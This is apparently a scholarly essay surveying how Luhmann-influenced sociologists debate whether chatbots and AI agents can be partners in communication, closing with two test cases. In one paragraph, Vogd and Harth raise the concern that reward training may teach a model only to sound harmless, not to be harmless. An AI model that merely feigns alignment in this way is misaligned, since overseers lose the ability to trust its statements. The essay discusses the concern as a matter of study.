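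Nassehi and Esposito agree more about what the machine contributes than their different vocabularies suggest. Both think it uses what large numbers of people have done to reveal something none of them knew. In Nassehi's typical case, however, a firm or public authority learns about the people whose data it holds, as when a shop analyses its customers' receipts. In Esposito's, one of those people asks the machine a question and gets a reply. Only the second case raises the question of whether the machine is a communication partner, which may be why Nassehi could write most of *Muster* without addressing it. Esposito also puts more emphasis on what is new about AI. Nassehi expects people to get used to AI agents as they did to the telephone, whereas Esposito suggests that generative AI may belong with language, writing and printing, because it lets people take part in communication without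 communicating with a human being.

Nassehi's and Esposito's terms conflict only in Nassehi's remark about his car's navigation device. Höntsch objects that Nassehi should have used Esposito's "virtual double contingency" there instead of plain "double contingency", although Höntsch does not accept that virtual double contingency is communication. Esposito's concept lets sociologists describe Siri or Alexa as what she has called "quasi-persons" without mistaking them for self-referential systems. How well it fits a navigation device depends on the device. It suits one that uses the speeds of other cars to steer drivers around a traffic jam, because that device returns the conduct of many users in processed form. Even Esposito's term is too strong for a device that only consults a stored map.

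Nassehi's best defence comes from his theory of society. As Dickel reports, he holds that modern people mostly deal with each other in roles. They pay at the supermarket till, obey a traffic officer or cite an author without considering what that person is thinking. If most human encounters are like this, a driver who reckons with her navigation device is doing nothing unusual, and a sociologist may use the ordinary term for her situation. This explains why the difference between a person and a device might not have interested Nassehi, but the difference remains, since a cashier whose thoughts nobody considers can still refuse a sale because she expects the customer to cheat her.

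Esposito has moved somewhat closer to his phrasing. In the 2024 essay she writes that the machine "seems" to reproduce double contingency "in a form of its own". Nassehi left out these qualifications, so Höntsch is right about the wording. But the objection applies to only one sentence of *Muster*, and Nassehi's explanation of digitalization doesn't depend on that sentence.

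## Other systems theorists and the points on which they disagree

Esposito thinks communication needs only one party who understands. Some of Luhmann's other readers think this is not enough, and others think she still gives the human mind too large a role. They disagree about whether both parties must be self-referential, whether it is enough that users attribute an utterance to the machine, and where the surprise in the machine's output comes from.

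### Must both parties be self-referential?

Höntsch thinks so, and he has a reason besides Luhmann's authority. He asks which of the three selections in a communication (information, utterance and understanding) something outside it can disturb. The sociologist Jost Halfmann had argued that a computer can disturb the information and a mind can disturb all three. Höntsch argues instead that a computer can disturb only the information, and a mind only the utterance and the understanding, because a computer can neither utter nor understand anything.

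He concludes that Esposito's virtual double contingency is a second way of processing information, which exists beside communication and can replace it, rather than a new kind of communication. He compares it to what the sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina calls sociality with objects, in which objects take the place of people as partners. On this view, a reader who asks a search engine instead of a librarian has found a way to do without a conversation partner.

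Höntsch mostly asserts that computers cannot understand. In 1991, the sociologist Peter Fuchs put the question in Luhmann's terms, asking whether computers can tell an utterance from its information. Harth and Lorenz report that he thought he could answer no without much proof, given the technology of the time. He called what remained "one-sidedly conscious" communication. Answering no needs more proof now, because if a user types that it is cold in here, a chatbot can give advice about heating or ask whether she is complaining. Its replies reflect the distinction between utterance and information, whether or not anything inside it grasps that distinction.

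In 2011, Baecker asked what any unit would need in order to take part in communication. He answered that it must be independent enough to form its own expectations and memory, able to distinguish itself from others, and complex enough to surprise others and itself. He wrote that "just about any unit" with these properties qualifies, but that the time of computers had "probably" not yet come. By 2016 he seemed to take for granted that social systems could include communication with computers. He also pointed out that spirits, gods and animals had counted as participants before modern society. Baecker therefore keeps self-reference as a condition but does not limit it to human beings.

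Harth and Lorenz drop double contingency as a condition for communication. Because nobody can look inside two parties and observe it, they regard it as an analytical tool that helps sociologists see social life as the solution to a problem. They argue that whether communication has occurred depends on whether further communication treats something as an utterance. If it depended on private understanding, any participant could declare at will that communication had or had not occurred.

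Harth and Lorenz propose to treat algorithms as a "productive irritation" of communication. In systems theory, an irritation is a disturbance from outside that a system deals with in its own way. Minds irritate communication constantly, and Harth and Lorenz think algorithms can do the same without handling meaning as minds do. They criticise Esposito for writing in 2001 that "sooner or later somebody must understand what the computer says". In their view, this brings back the human being whom Luhmann had moved out of society.

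Their argument shows that double contingency is hard to test for, but it does not show that communication can occur without it. A jury cannot observe intent either, so it infers intent from what the accused did.

Krönig (2025) argues in *Die Pathologien reiner Rekursivität* that a language model is recursive but not self-referential. A process is recursive if it applies a rule to the result of its own earlier step. Self-reference also requires the system to refer to something else and to distinguish itself from it. A person looking at a tree, for example, is aware of the tree and, in passing, of being the one who looks. If Krönig is right, data that refer only to other data are not self-referential either, although Nassehi calls them that.

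As evidence, Krönig cites work by Shumailov and colleagues (2024) on "model collapse", in which models degenerate because their training data contains the output of earlier models. He sees a similar disorder in an economy where payments refer only to further payments, not to goods. But model collapse concerns the choice of training data, so it is little evidence about a finished system that acts on its surroundings. An agent that runs a program, reads the error message and rewrites the code is responding to something other than its own output. This may not be reference in Krönig's full sense, but it is not pure recursion.

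Readers of the philosopher Gotthard Günther, who published a book on the consciousness of machines in 1957, disagree about what his work implies for computers. He held that information is a third thing, distinct from both matter and mind. Höntsch infers that a computer can process information and control its own changes of state without ever becoming an "I" or a genuine "you". Vogd and Harth, in *Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen*, read Günther as allowing for machines that develop something analogous to consciousness. They expect people to learn about themselves through dialogue with such machines.

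This affects what they say about AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human aims. Developers commonly reward a model for answers that human raters approve of. Vogd and Harth ask whether a model rewarded for saying that it would never harm people learns not to harm them or learns never to say that it wants to. They compare alignment to bringing up a child, who has to take on values and eventually apply them without supervision. Because people's aims conflict and are sometimes criminal, they would like machines that can refuse a request and give reasons rather than simply obey. Their general answer is communication, in which people and machines keep one another in check, much as social ties restrain people.

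Mutual control of this kind needs a machine that actually takes other people's expectations into account. A model that has only learned to sound harmless would be just as convincing in conversation but much less trustworthy. Harth co-wrote the 2017 article, in which the machine's inner workings hardly matter to whether it takes part in communication, and the book, in which they matter a great deal to whether anyone can trust it. The two positions are compatible only if taking part in communication requires much less of a machine than having values does.

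Whether sociologists ought to require two self-referential parties is a question of definition, which no experiment can settle. Experiments could partly answer whether a given machine meets the requirement. Researchers could put a software agent in the position of a driver at the single-lane bridge, change only what it knows about the other driver's expectations, and see whether it acts differently. They could also insert sentences it never wrote into the record of a conversation and check whether it recognises them as foreign. Passing both tests would be evidence that the agent has two of Baecker's properties, independence and self-reference. Krönig could still reply that a system can pass them without being aware of anything.

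### Is it enough that users attribute an utterance to the machine?

Harth and Lorenz illustrate their view with Amazon's personalised book recommendations. The customer cannot know how the algorithm works, but they say she has understood the recommendation by the time she presses the order button. This is weak evidence, because people also buy books they happen to see in a shop window, and a purchase shows only that the customer used the information. If she instead asked why Amazon keeps recommending cookery books to her, she would be responding to the recommendation as something that somebody or something had selected to tell her.

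They make a better argument using Fuchs's idea that communication always settles who or what counts as an address, meaning a possible source and recipient of utterances. When AlphaGo wins a game, for instance, people may treat the opponent as the program or as Demis Hassabis, who founded the company that built it. One person's impression does not decide this, so the walker who waves to a branch at dusk has not communicated with it, because nothing that follows confirms the branch as an address. With a chatbot, however, the only thing that follows may be its next reply. Counting that reply as confirmation assumes that it is communication, which is the point in dispute.

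Dickel (2022), in *Die Imagination der Kommunikation*, avoids this circle by asking which settings make it plausible to treat something as the source of an utterance, rather than whether machines, or even people, "can" communicate. The early chatbot ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum developed in 1966, gave short, vague answers that suited a therapist. People leave much unsaid in conversation and assume that a terse remark has an obvious meaning, so users supplied the meaning themselves. In 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, software that telephoned a hairdresser and booked an appointment. The person who answered had no reason to suspect a machine, since a telephone hides the body and such calls follow a routine.

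The attribution of personhood can also be brief. Dickel describes advertisements that present Amazon's assistant Alexa as both a named servant and a device with advantages over servants, because it never gets embarrassed when ordered to tell a joke. Owners may talk to such an assistant as a person and later sell or scrap it without hearing an objection. He adds that the friendly voice hides a large infrastructure of data centres and staff, some of whom may listen to conversations to train the software.

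Duplex's call to the hairdresser is hard to explain for anyone who thinks attribution is not enough for communication. The salon had a valid booking, and it would be odd to say that nobody had communicated anything to it. Höntsch could reply that the customer communicated with the salon through the software, as she might have done by letter. This explanation works for Duplex because a customer wanted the appointment, but it works less well for a chatbot's answer, whose content nobody intended.

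Höntsch considers this missing author a serious problem. Readers of a printed book can attribute it to a writer they have never met. He argues that information from a computer can't be attributed to anyone in this way, so further communication has nothing to connect to. This looks wrong as a prediction about what users do. Krönig cites research indicating that people thank ChatGPT and treat it as a person in other ways. They also argue with chatbots and ask them to explain themselves. Höntsch's argument is stronger on the question of who is accountable for the result, since a user cannot obtain damages from a chatbot.

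Krönig suggests stricter tests than politeness. He asks whether somebody can feel ashamed in front of ChatGPT, hold it responsible for its advice, or feel confirmed or called into question as a person by what it says. He takes from Hegel the idea that only someone I recognise as a subject can recognise me as one. He concedes that only people's reports about themselves can answer his questions. If many users reported shame, that would show that they recognise the machine as a subject, but not whether the machine recognises them.

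Dickel (2021), in *Wenn die Technik sprechen lernt*, recommends studying attribution by analysing conversations between users and machines turn by turn, to see what roles each assigns to the other. He also recommends interviewing designers and observing their work, which can reveal what expectations they build into a product. A user who asks what the machine meant, or reproaches it for a careless answer, is treating the reply as an utterance, while one who presses a button until a better answer appears is probably treating it as the output of a device. Such findings would show how far attribution goes and in which settings it fails. They could count against Höntsch's claim that communication has nothing to connect to, but they could not show that attribution is sufficient for communication.

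### Where does the surprise in an output come from?

Baecker describes machines as participants most directly in a 2017 passage that Dickel quotes. He defines digitalization, as a social and cultural process, as the rapidly increasing participation of "intelligent" machines in communication. In his account, others perceive and ascribe this intelligence because they find it hard or impossible to trace a machine's output to its input. Baecker thinks this change could lead to a "next society" after the modern one, while Nassehi sees digital technology as an expression of modern society.

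Krönig starts from the same opacity and draws the opposite conclusion. His example is Langton's Ant, a simple program in which an imaginary ant moves across a grid of squares. The ant turns right on a white square and left on a black one, changes the square's colour and moves forward one step. Its trail looks chaotic for thousands of steps, and then it begins to build a regular, repeating path. The rules allow only this outcome, which surprises an observer only because she could not work it out in advance, yet she may feel that the pattern must mean something. Krönig believes that chatbot users make the same mistake when they assume that the machine could have said something else and so read its answer as a choice.

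Baecker's and Krönig's inferences are both open to doubt. If Baecker's machines count as participants in communication because nobody can trace their outputs, then engineers could disqualify a machine by finding out how it works, which would be strange. Krönig's example fits the ant better than the chatbot, because many chatbots pick each next word partly at random from a weighted list and so could have given a different answer. This does not refute Krönig, since a die could also have landed differently and nobody thinks it chose how to land. A machine can be opaque or random without selecting its replies with the other party in mind.

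Vogd and Harth locate at least part of the selection in the machine. They argue that even a program with no freedom interprets its data, because it keeps some distinctions and drops others, and a slightly different program would have produced a different result. One could attribute a simple program's selection to the programmer, but this is harder with a trained network, whose developers did not set its connections one by one and often cannot say what it has learned. Vogd and Harth compare such a network to a child asked to tidy a room. Both show, or seem to show, a will of their own, and people readily ascribe subjectivity to both.

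"A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that a Claude model found the core algorithm for a famous logic problem without human input. The algorithm refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve the problem must grow exponentially with its size. The model therefore produced a result that no user already had.

This rules out the literal claim that machines only return their users' contingency. Esposito could reply that the algorithm was implicit in mathematics that people had written. But new theorems by human mathematicians are implicit in earlier mathematics in the same sense, so this would not distinguish machines from people. The example does not settle whether the model communicates, because newness concerns only the information, which is one of the three selections. Astronomers use telescopes to discover things nobody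 knew, without communicating with the telescopes.

Answering this question requires separating the possible sources of a surprising output. Developers could remove particular texts or user data, retrain the model and see whether the output disappears. Esposito's account fits well if the output disappears and badly if it survives many such removals. Baecker and Krönig make a different testable prediction, that users stop ascribing intelligence to a machine once they can follow how it arrived at an answer.

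### Two test cases

The verdicts in the table are inferences from these writers' arguments, not positions they have stated. In the first case, a tenant whose heating has failed asks a chatbot whether she may pay less rent, and withholds a fifth of it on the chatbot's advice. In the second, a printing firm's software agent bargains with a paper mill's agent. They agree on an order after exchanging forty messages, which nobody at either company reads.

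| Reading | The tenant and the chatbot | The two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Baecker | Communication, if the chatbot is complex enough for her to ascribe intelligence to it | Communication, if both agents have his three properties |
| Höntsch | A replacement for communication | Not communication |
| Harth and Lorenz | Communication, at the latest when she withholds the rent | Communication, if each message treats the last as an utterance |
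| Dickel | Depends on how she treats the reply | Open until somebody treats the agents as speakers |
| Krönig | Only apparent communication | Machines processing each other's output |

The tenant might have withheld the same amount after consulting a printed list of court decisions, so her action does not show which reading is right. Her response when the landlord objects is more informative. She may demand that the chatbot justify its advice, or she may conclude that the program is faulty and try another. In either case the landlord will hold her responsible for the missing rent. Höntsch, following the philosopher Arnold Gehlen, thinks people can answer for an action only within the institutions that make it possible. In this case, that means the law has to settle who is liable for bad advice, whether or not sociologists call the exchange communication.

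The readings differ more clearly on the paper order. Each agent could accept or refuse, and each adjusts its next bid to the other's last one. Anyone who considers this double contingency must say the same of the chatbot and the tenant, since the same model could be running both agents and the chatbot. So if the machine's own abilities determine whether an exchange is communication, the two cases should usually be judged the same way. If a person's attribution determines it, the tenant's exchange can be communication but the agents' bargaining cannot, at least until an auditor reads the file.

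Harth and Lorenz want to free the concept of communication from human minds, so they have reason to accept the second case. The messages could supply evidence. Suppose the mill's agent writes that 900 euros is its final offer. The printer's agent might reply only to the price, or it might answer that the mill said the same thing two messages ago and then lowered its price. The second reply distinguishes what the mill's agent offered from its act of calling the offer final, and an observer could find that distinction in the file without knowing how either agent works. If Harth and Lorenz still hesitated to call this communication, they would be relying on a human reader, as they do when they take a customer's pressing the order button to show that she has understood.
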